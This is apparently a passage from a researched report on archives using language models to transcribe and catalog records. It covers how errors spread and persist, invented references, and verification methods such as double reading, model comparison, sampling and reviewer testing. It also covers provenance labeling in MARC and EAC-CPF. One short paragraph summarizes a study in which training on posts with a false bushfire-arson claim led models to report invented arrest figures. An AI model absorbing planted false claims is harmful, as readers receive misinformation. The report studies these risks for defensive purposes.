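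Repeated rewriting can also distort the details it keeps. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, the £50,000 had become a $50,000 fine given to a bus. After 100, it was $50,000 in compensation given to a small car for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. On news articles, the same model lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Tighter instructions and less random word choice reduced the distortion.

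Newer models are much better at this but still not safe. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including genealogy. Each model had to make a change and then reverse it, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original document every time.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
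|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The loss slows here too. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 96.8 percent in each of the ten round trips, its final score would have been 72, lower than its actual score. Some of the slowing probably comes from averaging, since a few fragile documents may degrade badly early on while others hardly change. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, and the models gave no sign that they had made them. Giving four of the models tools for editing files made the results slightly worse.

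Archives can avoid most of this by keeping a fixed copy of the original text and having models work from it. This is the best objection to all of the experiments, because each one feeds the model's last output back in as its next input. The objection fails only where someone has already replaced the original or lost track of it.

People also distort summaries of summaries, and not necessarily less than language models do. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarized research studies in a chain, each working from the previous person's summary. The greatest damage was to the outcomes and conclusions, not to minor details such as how long a study lasted.

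Published archive descriptions can also end up in training data. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) tested this route with social media posts that carried a false claim about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires. Models trained on the posts then wrote a short news brief about a police update. The prompt didn't mention arrests, but one model reported 183 arrested arsonists and another reported 13 arrests. Models trained on corrected or neutral posts also made mistakes, so not every error came from the false posts. One wrong catalog entry among billions of pages would presumably have a far weaker effect than training aimed at a single claim.

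We also can't tell from the experiments how often anyone repeats a catalog description. Many descriptions have hardly any readers. If later texts repeated 1 percent of the 1,800 surviving errors, 18 would spread, and most of those might be trivial.

### Why a correction may not catch up

An archivist can fix an error in an online catalog in a minute, whereas a mistake in a printed guide would stay on library shelves for decades. This is the strongest objection to the idea that errors become permanent, but the fix changes only the archive's own copy. The historian's book, a portal that imported the catalog last year, and a summary in somebody's shared folder all still contain the error.

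*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested models on questions, giving them the underlying evidence and notes left over from earlier work. When the notes included both an outdated note and a corrected one, the more capable models followed the correction. Without the corrected note, every model tended to follow the outdated one, with reliance scores between 0.69 and 0.97, even though the evidence was still there. The models were small, so a frontier model might go back to the evidence more often. Still, an archive that corrects an error should probably keep a visible note of the change next to the record instead of silently replacing the text, at least where old copies are in circulation.

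Such a note can disappear when software condenses a long history. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) tested this on a history with two corrections. A frontier model's summaries usually omitted almost all of the trail connecting the answer to its corrections. When given the complete trail in ordinary prose, the model produced an exactly correct result in all 40 trials. In another of the paper's tests, the condensed version preserved the current truth, so a summary can lose the trail and still keep the right answer. But someone who later finds two conflicting versions would need the trail to know which one to believe.

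In practice, an error in a summary cannot be corrected once the source is gone. Government offices lawfully destroy most of their files after a set period, and a summary kept in a different system may outlast the file. This is more of a risk for working summaries than for catalog descriptions, because archives mainly describe records they intend to keep. In archives, the usual obstacle to correction is restricted access. A file may be closed for decades for privacy reasons, and until it opens, outside researchers can see only its description.

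### References that chatbots invent

Archives also get requests for things that don't exist. Doug McQuirter, the reference archivist at the Hagley Library in Delaware, describes a sharp increase in questions prepared with chatbots in *AI for Archival Research?* (2026). He writes that the chatbots list nonexistent items and new material that the library has not processed yet, so researchers search in vain. The archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross have also published a warning about references that AI tools make up.

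A reference invented by a chatbot outside the archive is much easier to catch than a bad description in the archive's catalog, because the catalog itself may be accurate. McQuirter therefore asks researchers to check what they find against Hagley's four databases. This would not help with a bad description, because researchers would find the same error in the catalog, apparently confirmed by the institution.

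The two could combine if someone published an invented reference without checking it and later writers cited the publication. So far, though, the documented harm is wasted time for researchers and staff. McQuirter also sees a benefit in AI searches, which bring up Hagley's collections for people who had not known about them.

### Has anyone documented the whole chain?

No published case seems to show a model's error passing review, entering an archive's catalog without a mark, spreading to later texts and then resisting correction. The evidence covers these steps separately. Most of it comes from laboratories, and some comes from material unrelated to archives.

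The reported refusal of asylum to a woman and child from Morocco comes closest to an error becoming part of institutional memory. If the report is right, an official didn't catch an invented document, and it ended up in the decision. But a newspaper found out, so the error was not remembered as fact.

An error that became part of institutional memory might go unnoticed because everybody would believe it. Archives have also used these models for only about three years, and the process might take decades. This could explain a lack of known cases, but that lack isn't evidence that such errors exist, so it is better to search for them. An archive that keeps old versions of its catalog could take errors it has already corrected and search for the old wording in books, theses, portals and chatbot answers. The search would be easiest for a made-up name or collection title, which could hardly have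 come from anywhere else.

Until someone does this, the argument is weakest on how often people reuse a faulty description and how long the error then lasts. There are at least rough figures for the error rates.

### Is an imperfect description better than none?

A record that nobody has described is already close to forgotten. So many collections are still unprocessed that the alternative to a machine-written description is often no description at all. In the illustration with full review, 98,200 of the 100,000 descriptions would be sound, and readers could find records that had been almost impossible to find before. For most collections, that benefit would outweigh the 1,800 errors.

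Konstantinidis and colleagues built a semantic search system on the model-corrected text of the Swiss newspaper archive and measured how well it placed relevant articles in the top ten results. Traditional keyword search scored about 66 out of 100, and the new system scored about 87. Any errors that the corrections introduced also enter the index that later answers depend on, but users are much more likely to find the article they need.

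However, most of the improvement this study measured was in search rather than description. Its users find the newspaper article itself and can read it. An archive could therefore get much of the benefit by improving its transcriptions and search, without publishing any new statements about what the records mean. This only works for collections with readable text, because nobody can search unlabeled photographs until a person or a model describes them.

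The argument that a machine's description is better than nothing is also stronger for some errors than for others. A vague description of a letter that had none leaves readers almost no worse off. A false one can do damage if it names the wrong man as a thief, or if it leads a researcher to look for typhoid in the wrong decade and conclude that there was no outbreak. The argument doesn't apply where a human description already exists, so replacing that description with a machine's version needs a stronger justification.

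If a rough description brings in a reader who opens the box and reports a mistake, the institution learns something. But if the archive counts the collection as finished because every field is full, the description may discourage anyone from looking at the records again, whereas an empty catalog entry would at least show that there is still work to do.

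## How archivists propose to check the output

An archive can catch many of a model's errors before anyone relies on them. The checks work best when staff plan them before the model starts writing. Archivists and historians have proposed repeated readings, comparisons between models, required citations, fixed forms and several kinds of human review. Researchers have tested some of these practices, though rarely on catalog descriptions.

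### The Prison Blueprint workflow

The team transcribing the Havana prison registers expects its model to make mistakes, so it made looking for them part of the work. Sanjurjo calls this "verification by design". It has five parts:

1. Two readings of the same page take place blind, so neither can influence the other.
2. Each field has its own confidence level, so a clearly written name can't hide a doubtful date in the same entry.
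3. The database keeps what was on the page in one field and what someone inferred from context in another, with the evidence for the inference.
4. The team records corrections in sequence and doesn't silently overwrite the earlier value.
5. People make any judgment that would change what the record means, in discussion with the colleagues in Havana who know the books best.

The double reading mainly guards against omission, the model's typical error on these registers. If one reading includes a death noted in the margin and the other doesn't, the team can see the difference. The separate fields make fabrication easier to spot. If a clerk wrote only a ditto mark under "offense", one field would contain the ditto mark and the other "theft", with the line above as evidence. If the model had skipped a line, a later reader could work out why the offense was wrong. Keeping corrections in sequence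 lets someone undo a mistaken correction, though it doesn't find errors.

Sanjurjo gives no figures for how many errors the method catches or how much time it takes. The computing is probably cheap. The University of New Mexico's *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* uses a similar double reading: Gemini and Claude transcribe Spanish registers in parallel, and software merges the results. A 300-page register takes about 12 hours and costs about $75, or 25 cents a page, so 20,000 pages would cost about $5,000. The merged text is good enough for searching but not for citation, and dates are still inconsistent.

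Having people check the output costs far more than generating it. In a project on Thomas Edison's papers, COSMOS Lab measured an AI processing cost of $0.0016 for a single-page letter and projected about $245 for all 149,619 documents if most are that short. The system keeps the raw AI output and exports only documents that a person has accepted. If each document took three minutes to accept, the whole set would take almost 7,500 hours.

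An early version of the Edison software, which COSMOS Lab later replaced, sorted its review queue by confidence. That would save time if the ratings were reliable. In Hribar's tests on Slovenian records, AI services' stated confidence often didn't match their performance. An archive that plans to skip "high confidence" entries should therefore check a sample of them first.

### Why a second reading may add little

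If each of two readings misses 20 percent of the marginal notes, it's tempting to multiply:

share missed by both = 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

The answer of 4 percent is right only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss in one reading makes a miss in the other no more likely. Suppose a register has 100 marginal notes, of which 80 are clear and 20 are faint. If both readings miss exactly the faint ones, each misses 20 percent, and so do the two together. In general, if p is the share that each reading misses and r is the correlation between their misses:

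share missed by both = p² + r · p(1 − p)

With p at 0.20, the result ranges from 4 percent when r is 0 to 20 percent when r is 1.

Two runs of the same model are likely to be near the bad end of that range. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions asking for rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. If misses on a prison register were correlated to the same degree, two runs of one model would leave 18.5 percent of the notes missed by both, and two different models would leave 13.5 percent.

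Guessing quantities is a very different task from reading handwriting, so these two results are only illustrations. But the reason for the correlation probably applies to both. Repeated runs differ because the software picks tokens partly at random, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that this random part really was independent. What the runs shared was the model's average error on each question, which no number of repetitions removes. They calculated how many independent answers a group of N is worth:

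effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.906 between runs, thirty runs provide about as much information as 1.1 independent runs. An archive that runs one model twice will catch its random errors but not those it makes consistently, such as ignoring faint notes or modernizing old spellings. A person is a better second reader because people and models probably tend to make different errors, although both have trouble with faint notes.

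### Comparing several models

The best test of comparing models' transcriptions of historical records is in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a post on Generative History, a blog about AI and historical research. The test used 10,060 words of English-language records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gemini 3 Pro's transcription had 139 errors, not counting capitalization and punctuation. Software flagged every word where a transcription by Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7 differed from Gemini 3 Pro's.

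Of the 374 flags, 106 marked real errors. A person who reviewed only the flagged words, about 4 percent of the text, could correct 76 percent of the errors. Each flag takes a few seconds to check.

The other 33 errors were words that all three models got wrong in the same way. If each model misread 1.4 percent of words at random, almost none of the 139 errors would be common to all three:

expected shared errors = 139 × 0.014² ≈ 0.03

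About a third of the shared errors were modernized or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" for the writer's "Mooss". Another third were mostly page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page. None changed the meaning of a text, but three were misread dates or numbers and five were small deletions. Comparing the models' outputs can't catch these errors when every model makes the same one.

The test used English records, and its author builds transcription software based on the method. One reader commented that no other model matches Gemini on Polish handwriting, which leaves little to compare Gemini's transcriptions with. The method is also harder to use on descriptions, because two good summaries rarely use the same words. Archivists could still compare fields with short values, such as date and creator.

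Comparison works here because a person settles each disagreement. The older method of having one model correct another's transcription no longer helps. Generative History reports that the newest models introduce about as many errors as they fix.

Letting models vote has a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, though, at least one model was right. A person who examined every disagreement would therefore nearly always have seen the right answer, even though the vote often missed it.

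Models from different companies can still make the same errors, and comparing their transcriptions will not reveal those. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. As transcription improves, comparison may therefore find a smaller share of the remaining errors.

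#### Combining models on archival descriptions

In *Automated Archival Descriptions with Federated Intelligence of LLMs*, Groppe, Marquet and colleagues (2025) had Grok 3, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each describe 22 units from the archive of the German trade union confederation. One agent checked the structure and format of each description and sent back any that failed. Grok 3 then combined the four descriptions of each unit into one, taking the best entry for each element and checking it against the document.

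The combined descriptions scored 0.90 out of 1 for agreement with archivists' own descriptions and with the archival standard. That was only 2 percent better than Grok 3 alone, though Groppe and colleagues call it superior performance. Dates improved most, by 15 percent. Summaries of content improved by 1 percent, titles did not improve, and the score for extent fell by 2 percent. For most archives, this is a small improvement for the work of running four models and then a fifth step.

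The scores are open to doubt because Grok 3, the judge, graded its own descriptions and the combined ones it had written, and models tend to rate their own output higher. With only 22 units, a 2 percent difference could also be due to chance. Groppe and colleagues attribute the lower score for extent to the comparison with the archivists' descriptions. For one document, the system wrote "3 pages, digital document (PDF)" and lost points because the archivist had written only "3 pages".

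### Required citations

An archive can require a model to cite the page that supports each statement. This should expose fabrication, since a reviewer who opens the page will find no support for the statement. *ArchiveLens* (Wu, Yang and Deng, 2026) applies the idea to 445 fire insurance maps of Chicago. Its assistant is supposed to answer only from map records that it has retrieved and can cite, but this design rule can't by itself guarantee that the cited record supports the answer.

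*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) shows how a citation can mislead. Researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from published sources, then had a model check the data. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also reported that 40 cells with swapped rows or columns were correct, and cited page numbers for them. It caught one of four random excerpts unrelated to the source, and gave specific page numbers for two of the others.

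A page number doesn't show that a claim is supported until someone reads the page. A short quotation would be easier to check, because ordinary software can test whether the exact words appear there. That test would catch an invented quotation at almost no cost, but not a real quotation that fails to support the claim. Neither kind of citation reveals an omission, since a model can't cite a page for something it left out.

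### Fixed forms

Software can also reject any output that doesn't fit a schema, which defines the fields in a record and the kind of value each may contain. Migliorini Filho, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Vidya*, built such a system at a university museum in Brazil and call it a "digital straitjacket". They write that it strictly regulates the model to prevent hallucinations.

Measured accuracy was 85 percent on 50 documents, a mix of newspapers and scanned photographs. The schema checks that a date is in the right format, not that it is correct, so it would accept 1871 where the register has 1874. A schema that requires a value in every field may also lead the model to fabricate, as Usman's experiment with required forms suggests, so an archive should allow "unknown" wherever the source may not have the answer.

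Schemas are still worth using because they catch missing fields and malformed values automatically, and other software can then read the records. Migliorini Filho and colleagues estimate that their system could describe 28,480 newspaper editions in 45 to 60 days, compared with 18.5 years for people, at about 1.5 percent of the labor cost. But the estimate doesn't include the time needed to check the results.

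### Looking for what the model missed

The American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a collaboration between the Library of Congress and the broadcaster GBH, uses AI to find evidence and leaves the description to catalogers. It has the equivalent of two full-time catalogers and a grant to digitize 150,000 tapes in four years. King, Mango and colleagues (2026) explain in *Outside the Black Box* that the most useful facts about a program often appear on screen for a few seconds, in the credits or in a caption with a speaker's name. An image classifier finds these frames and puts them on one page, so a cataloger doesn't have to search through the video.

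The page can also show a random sample of frames that the classifier did not select. If several of them contain captions, the cataloger knows, without watching the whole program, that the classifier is missing some. This works best for errors that follow a pattern, because a small sample is unlikely to include an isolated missed caption.

Staff and interns did most of the work at the start, when they labeled more than 100,000 images to train the classifier. King and colleagues don't say how often the sample has revealed a problem, but the archive has made more than 34,000 of these pages since mid-2024, so the method is practical.

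They used speech transcripts in a similar way for 8,000 radio recordings from Puerto Rico. About 2,000 had no description beyond an identification number, and quality checks showed that more than 4,000 others had metadata for the wrong recording. The transcripts contained invented text, especially where there was only music, but they were good enough for catalogers to identify programs and subjects.

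For summaries, the most promising check is the one that Fox and colleagues tried on clinical notes, which lists the facts in the source and then looks for each one in the summary. Suppose 100 of 1,000 archival summaries lack something important. At the rates they measured for their more sensitive version, the check would flag about 37 of those and 56 sound ones:

flags = 100 × 0.369 + 900 × 0.062 ≈ 93

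A person could review 93 summaries instead of 1,000, but 63 faulty ones would remain. The other version caught only 25 percent of the faulty summaries, but it wrongly flagged less than 3 percent and identified the missing fact each time, so its flags were much quicker to check. Neither rewording the instructions nor having several judges vote produced usable results.

### Reviewing every item or a sample

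Reviewing every description can remove errors, while reviewing a random sample mainly shows how common they are. At three minutes each, 100,000 descriptions would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A sample of 300 would take 15 hours.

A sample of 300 can support a fairly strong conclusion if it is random and every record in it is clean. If 1 percent of all records were faulty, each record picked at random would have a 0.99 chance of being clean, and n records would all be clean with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, that probability must be no more than 0.05:

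n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so n = 299

| To show that fewer than this share are faulty | Random records needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The top row is roughly what the Library of Congress's 95 percent threshold would allow in a single field. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 clean records are as informative for a million descriptions as for 100,000. If one record in the sample is faulty, the archive needs a sample of about 475 records with no other faults to reach the same conclusion about the 1 percent limit.

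Even if a sample of 299 descriptions contains no errors, almost 1,000 of 100,000 descriptions could still be faulty. The sample can also miss a poorly described series in an otherwise well-described collection. If the descriptions of typed reports are nearly perfect and those of handwritten letters are poor, an archive should sample the two groups separately.

The calculation applies only to faults that reviewers can see. If they notice 30 percent of faults, finding none in a sample of 299 shows only that fewer than about 3.3 percent of descriptions are faulty. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take a sample of nearly 1,000 records with no faults found. An archive therefore needs some idea of what share of faults its reviewers catch before it can interpret a sample.

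### How many errors reviewers catch

In the experiment behind the 30 percent figure, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians were qualified to find the errors and could edit the drafts freely, but epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of them failed to deal adequately with each error. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics.

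One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied it with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten figures beside the original table, so the task needed no specialist knowledge. The researchers chose which figures would be wrong.

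Participants who had to enter the right value when they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it. Most cataloging software presumably also requires reviewers to fix the mistakes they find. An archive could let reviewers flag a field with one click and leave the correction for later, although someone would still have to make it.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age or other demographics did. Skeptics caught more errors, and people who favored automation accepted more bad suggestions. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. A manager might therefore want to include at least one reviewer who is skeptical of the tool.

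Review may also fail to remove all the invented material from a draft. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared AI-drafted and physician-written summaries after junior doctors had edited both. The AI drafts needed over 20 percent less editing and were more complete afterward, but senior physicians rated them as containing slightly more invented material, by about one point on a ten-point scale.

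Fatigue probably makes all of this worse. Participants in these two detection experiments checked ten figures or 18 messages, but a cataloger might check a hundred records in a day. Errors may also be much rarer in a catalog than in an experiment where nearly a quarter of the drafts are faulty, and it's harder to stay alert for rare errors.

An archive can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding descriptions with known errors to the review queue. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, they are probably catching around 60 percent of similar real ones. The test takes few resources, but staff have to include omissions and framing shifts among the planted errors and remove every planted error before publication.

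### Errors that only specialists notice

In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, describes a problem that more careful checking may not solve. She asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It listed the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. In the same session, it cited a real reference to the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, but in a later session it generated the false claim that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In another session, it returned a "scholarly resource" that was a neo-Nazi edition.

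Waddington caught these problems because she already knew the material, and she says that people who need the tool more would miss such failures.

A reviewer of archival descriptions usually has the record to compare with the text. Anyone who can read the handwriting can see when a summary omits a death noted in the margin. But catching some errors takes outside knowledge as well. When Waddington asked a system to describe an antisemitic German election poster, it identified a group of caricatured Jewish politicians as idealized "Aryans". A reviewer who didn't know the relevant history could look at the poster and still approve that description, which reversed the poster's meaning.

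*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a similar case in medicine, in which one AI draft recorded procedures that nobody had performed. Five of six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is consistent with Waddington's account, but a single error is weak evidence.

To check the output, the Prison Blueprint team involves colleagues in Havana who know the registers. Many archives don't have a specialist for every collection. They could send specialists only the descriptions that depend on interpretation, such as those of cartoons and propaganda, and have other staff check dates and page counts.

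### What professional guidance recommends

Colavizza and Jaillant (2026) give the most direct guidance for archivists in *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists*, published by the Archives and Records Association of the UK and Ireland. They say archivists must review all AI-generated draft descriptions and keywords and treat them as "non-authoritative suggestions". For chatbots, they want clear links back to the records and a statement of which collections the system covers.

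Much of their advice is about preparation. An archive should document what it hasn't digitized and why, keep basic information about each item, and give the model copies so that the originals stay unchanged. This could prevent some of the errors seen in the 4-H test, where ChatGPT had no information about the collection and made some up. The guidelines advise archives to do this work before adopting another tool.

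Reviewing everything is the safest rule, but it takes a lot of staff time, and the guidelines don't specify how many reviewers or minutes are needed. Review doesn't necessarily cancel the savings. American University estimates that Seeklight has roughly tripled its metadata output, even with staff still checking records. But an archive with a backlog of millions of pages couldn't review everything. It would have to publish fewer descriptions or review only the riskiest fields and a random sample of the rest.

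Colavizza and Jaillant also want archives to decide in advance how they will evaluate a project. For descriptions, they suggest measuring archivists' ratings of accuracy, staff time saved, and the proportion of drafts that archivists accept with minor edits. Automation bias makes the last two harder to interpret, because they improve both when the model gets better and when reviewers stop looking closely. Planting errors in the drafts would help to distinguish between these causes.

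Broadcasters' archives give similar advice in more general terms. *The future of archives with generative AI* (2025), from FIAT/IFTA, the international federation of television archives, gives archivists the job of setting quality thresholds that separate established fact from conjecture, but doesn't propose a numerical threshold. It also calls for every change to leave an auditable trace.

The federation's *Changing Sceneries, Changing Roles Part XII*, published in October 2026, calls human validation essential and adds that AI models need continuous monitoring because content and terminology change. Models are also withdrawn. According to a reader's comment on Generative History, Google has already shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, the baseline in the transcription test. An archive that switches to a replacement can't assume that its old error rate still applies. Checking a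 new sample of 300 records would take about two working days at three minutes each.

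## How archives mark and document machine-written descriptions

Labeling a description as machine-written helps readers decide how far to trust it, and a detailed label lets the archive find and replace a faulty batch. Suppose a model wrote 100,000 descriptions in 40 batches of 2,500, and staff later discover that it misread the dates throughout one batch. If each description has a batch number, they need to recheck only 2,500 of them, which takes 125 hours at three minutes each. If the label is only "AI-generated", they may have to recheck all 100,000, which takes 5,000 hours.

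### What to record

For each statement that a model writes, an archive would ideally record:

- the model and its version
- the date
- the full prompt
- the context supplied, such as a page image or the series description
- the page or passage that supports the statement
- who reviewed it, and when
- what the reviewer changed

The recorded context helps explain errors. ChatGPT invented collection names in the 4-H test when it had only a scan, so an archivist who sees "context: one page" in an old entry knows to doubt the collection name. The record of reviewers' changes helps archivists judge how thorough the review was. Staff at American University had to revise most of Seeklight's subject headings, so if a similar project's log contained almost no changes to subject headings, the reviewers were probably not checking them.

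Documenting machine-written descriptions takes less work than it might seem, because the model, date, prompt and often much of the context are the same for a whole batch. The archive can store these details once and link each statement to that record. Editing software can log the reviewer's changes.

Commercial tools don't always keep this information. Davis and colleagues note that Seeklight does not store prompts. Harvard's *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT*, guidance for catalogers with screenshots from February 2025, warns that Alma does not save the images or PDFs that staff upload. The assistant also reads only the first four pages of a PDF, which could explain why a summary of a 60-page report omits its conclusions. Staff should keep their own copies of what they gave the model so that such omissions can be traced later.

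Even a complete log may not let anyone repeat the process. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) point out that an AI system's exact output is often impossible to recreate. An archive should therefore save the model's original text as well as the edited version.

### An entry before and after documentation

Here is an invented catalog entry for the 1911 committee minute, as a model might write it:

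> Title: Sanitary Committee minutes, 14 March 1911
>
> Description: Ellen Dunn asked the committee to repair the drain in Tanner's Court. The committee postponed the repair for a year because it lacked funds.
>
> Subject: Drainage

After review and documentation, readers would see this:

> Title: Sanitary Committee minutes, 14 March 1911
>
> Description: Ellen Dunn asked the committee to repair the drain in Tanner's Court, where two children had died of typhoid. The committee postponed the repair for a year.
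>
> Subject: Drainage
>
> Note: A language model drafted this entry on 2 October 2026. An archivist checked the title and description against the minute, but not the subject.

A link in the note could open the full history:

| Part of the entry | Writer | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Model, batch 17 | Page 42, sentence 1 | R. Shah, 9 October 2026, no change |
| Dunn's request | Model, batch 17 | Page 42, sentence 4 | R. Shah, 9 October 2026, no change |
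| Typhoid deaths | R. Shah | Page 42, sentence 5 | Added 9 October 2026 |
| Postponement | Model, batch 17 | Page 42, sentence 7 | R. Shah deleted "because it lacked funds", 9 October 2026 |
| Subject | Model, batch 17 | None recorded | Not checked |

The record for batch 17 would list the model (say, ExampleModel 3.2), the full prompt and the context, which was the series description and a scan of each page.

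If a historian has already quoted the old version, the archive can now show that the lack of funds came from the model, not the minute. Staff can also search the rest of batch 17 for other invented reasons.

### Where to put it in a library catalog

Libraries exchange catalog records in a format called MARC, which has a numbered field for each kind of information. The Library of Congress' *883* (2020) defines the field for metadata provenance. The field dates from 2012 and at first covered only machine-generated metadata, but a 2020 revision extended it to metadata created by people. Each 883 field links to the field it documents and can record whether a machine wrote all, part or none of that field. It can also hold the name of the process, the date, the institution and a confidence value from 0 to 1.

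The description in the invented entry would look roughly like this, where 520 is the summary field, "1\p" links the two fields, and the 1 after 883 means "partially machine-generated":

```
520 ## $8 1\p $a Ellen Dunn asked the committee to repair the drain...
883 1# $8 1\p $a ExampleModel 3.2, batch 17 $d 20261002
```

The field can also hold an expiry date. In one of the Library's examples, a classification number that a program assigned in January 2012 was valid until the end of 2014. Archives could use this date to schedule another check of machine-written text when better models are likely to be available.

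Field 883 has no dedicated place for the prompt or the reviewer, but it can include the web address of a description of the process, and an archive could record both in that description. The confidence value is supposed to reflect the institution's confidence. Hribar found that models' own ratings can be unreliable, so copying them into the field would be a mistake.

Each code also covers a whole field rather than individual sentences. The code for the entry above shows that a machine wrote part of the summary, but not that a person added the mention of the typhoid deaths.

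The bigger weakness of field 883 is that libraries don't have to use it and can't easily search for it. According to OCLC's *883 Metadata Provenance (R)*, every part of the field is optional, and the field is not indexed in WorldCat, OCLC's shared catalog, which is the largest and combines the catalogs of thousands of libraries. A librarian therefore can't find a faulty batch in WorldCat by searching field 883 for the model's name.

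### Where to put it in archival descriptions

Archivists mostly use other formats. They use Encoded Archival Description (EAD) for finding aids and EAC-CPF to describe the people, families and organizations that created the records. Bredenberg (2026) reports in *TS-EAS is happy to announce the updated EAS Suite!* that new versions of both came out on July 31, 2026.

EAC-CPF can document individual statements. In the Society of American Archivists' *Encoded Archival Context* (2026), the maintenance history lists events such as the creation or revision of an entry, and each event must name the person, institution or system responsible. Text in the description can link to one or more of these events and to a source. For example, a sentence on the history of the Sanitary Committee could link to the event in which a model drafted it, the event in which an archivist corrected it, and the minute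 book as its source. The society's best-practice page, *Maintenance agency, history and status*, says that an event can record the origin and time of any assertion in the entry.

An event can also include the type of agent responsible. The Society of American Archivists (2025) added an attribute for agent type to its draft of the new EAD as well. The official term for software is "mechanism", which the Society's *agentType* defines broadly enough to include a database or a style sheet. The term covers both a language model and a script that reformats dates, so the archive also has to name the model.

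Inconsistent terms and default settings could make these labels unreliable. The example on the best-practice page uses "machine", but the official list uses "mechanism", so a search for one term would miss entries with the other. In ArchivesSpace, a program for managing archival collections, the agent type in the maintenance history of records about people and organizations defaults to "Human", according to the program's *JSON Schema*. Someone who overlooks that setting could credit a model's text to a person, which is worse than having no label because it gives readers a false reason to trust the text.

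A finding aid may also have a revision statement, a line that gives the date and nature of a change. An archive can use this line to disclose machine-written descriptions without new software, for example by writing "Item descriptions drafted by a language model, October 2026; titles checked by staff." This warns readers but doesn't identify which descriptions came from which batch.

None of these places can hold a full account of how an archive used a model. Researchers at InterPARES, an international project on trustworthy digital records, use the term "paradata" for documentation of how someone carried out an automated process. For a cataloging project, this could include the batch records, pre-launch test results, the sampling plan, and the reasons for choosing one model over another. Paradata is itself a record of the archive's work. The archive should keep it for as long as the descriptions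 are in use, and can link to it from a field such as 883.

### What institutions require

American University has one of the more detailed public policies. After staff revise a record, the director of technical services adds a note that the item "is described with AI-generated metadata and may not be 100% accurate". The note directs readers to the policy, American University Library (2025), which lists 12 kinds of field that may contain machine-written text, along with audiovisual transcripts. Staff review every title, description and subject, and check other fields selectively, using samples and the AI's confidence scores. Readers can email corrections to the archive.

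The notice covers the whole record, so it looks the same for a title that a person corrected and a place name that nobody checked. Readers also can't tell which of the 12 kinds of field a machine filled in for a given item.

The University of Virginia Library's *Archives and Artificial Intelligence*, issued on January 27, 2026, requires staff to be able to trace AI output used for discovery or description to specific source items and collections. This would help a reviewer more than a general warning would, because the reviewer would know which sources to check. But the statement doesn't cover labels for readers, and it applies only to the university's special collections library.

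The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) recommends that libraries clearly disclose when and how they use AI in public services and in developing content. Each library decides which uses to disclose, such as any beyond help with spelling and grammar. The guidance also recommends that staff with relevant expertise keep final authority over metadata, and that local procedures cover documentation and the correction of errors. It doesn't prescribe a label or a catalog field, so two libraries following it could mark the same kind of text differently.

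The Trust in Archives Initiative's *AI Toolkit for Archives* (2026) deals with the related problem of how to describe film, sound and other audiovisual material that AI has generated or altered. Archives need to label such material differently from AI-written descriptions, because "AI-generated" beside a photograph could mean either that the picture is fake or that it is genuine and a model wrote its caption.

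In a call to action from a group led by the Library of Congress, Murray and Sternfeld ask libraries, archives and museums to invest in research, work together, press vendors for open and trustworthy provenance data, and share results quickly. The request about vendors is probably the most useful for descriptions, because an archive can't easily document a prompt that its software doesn't save.

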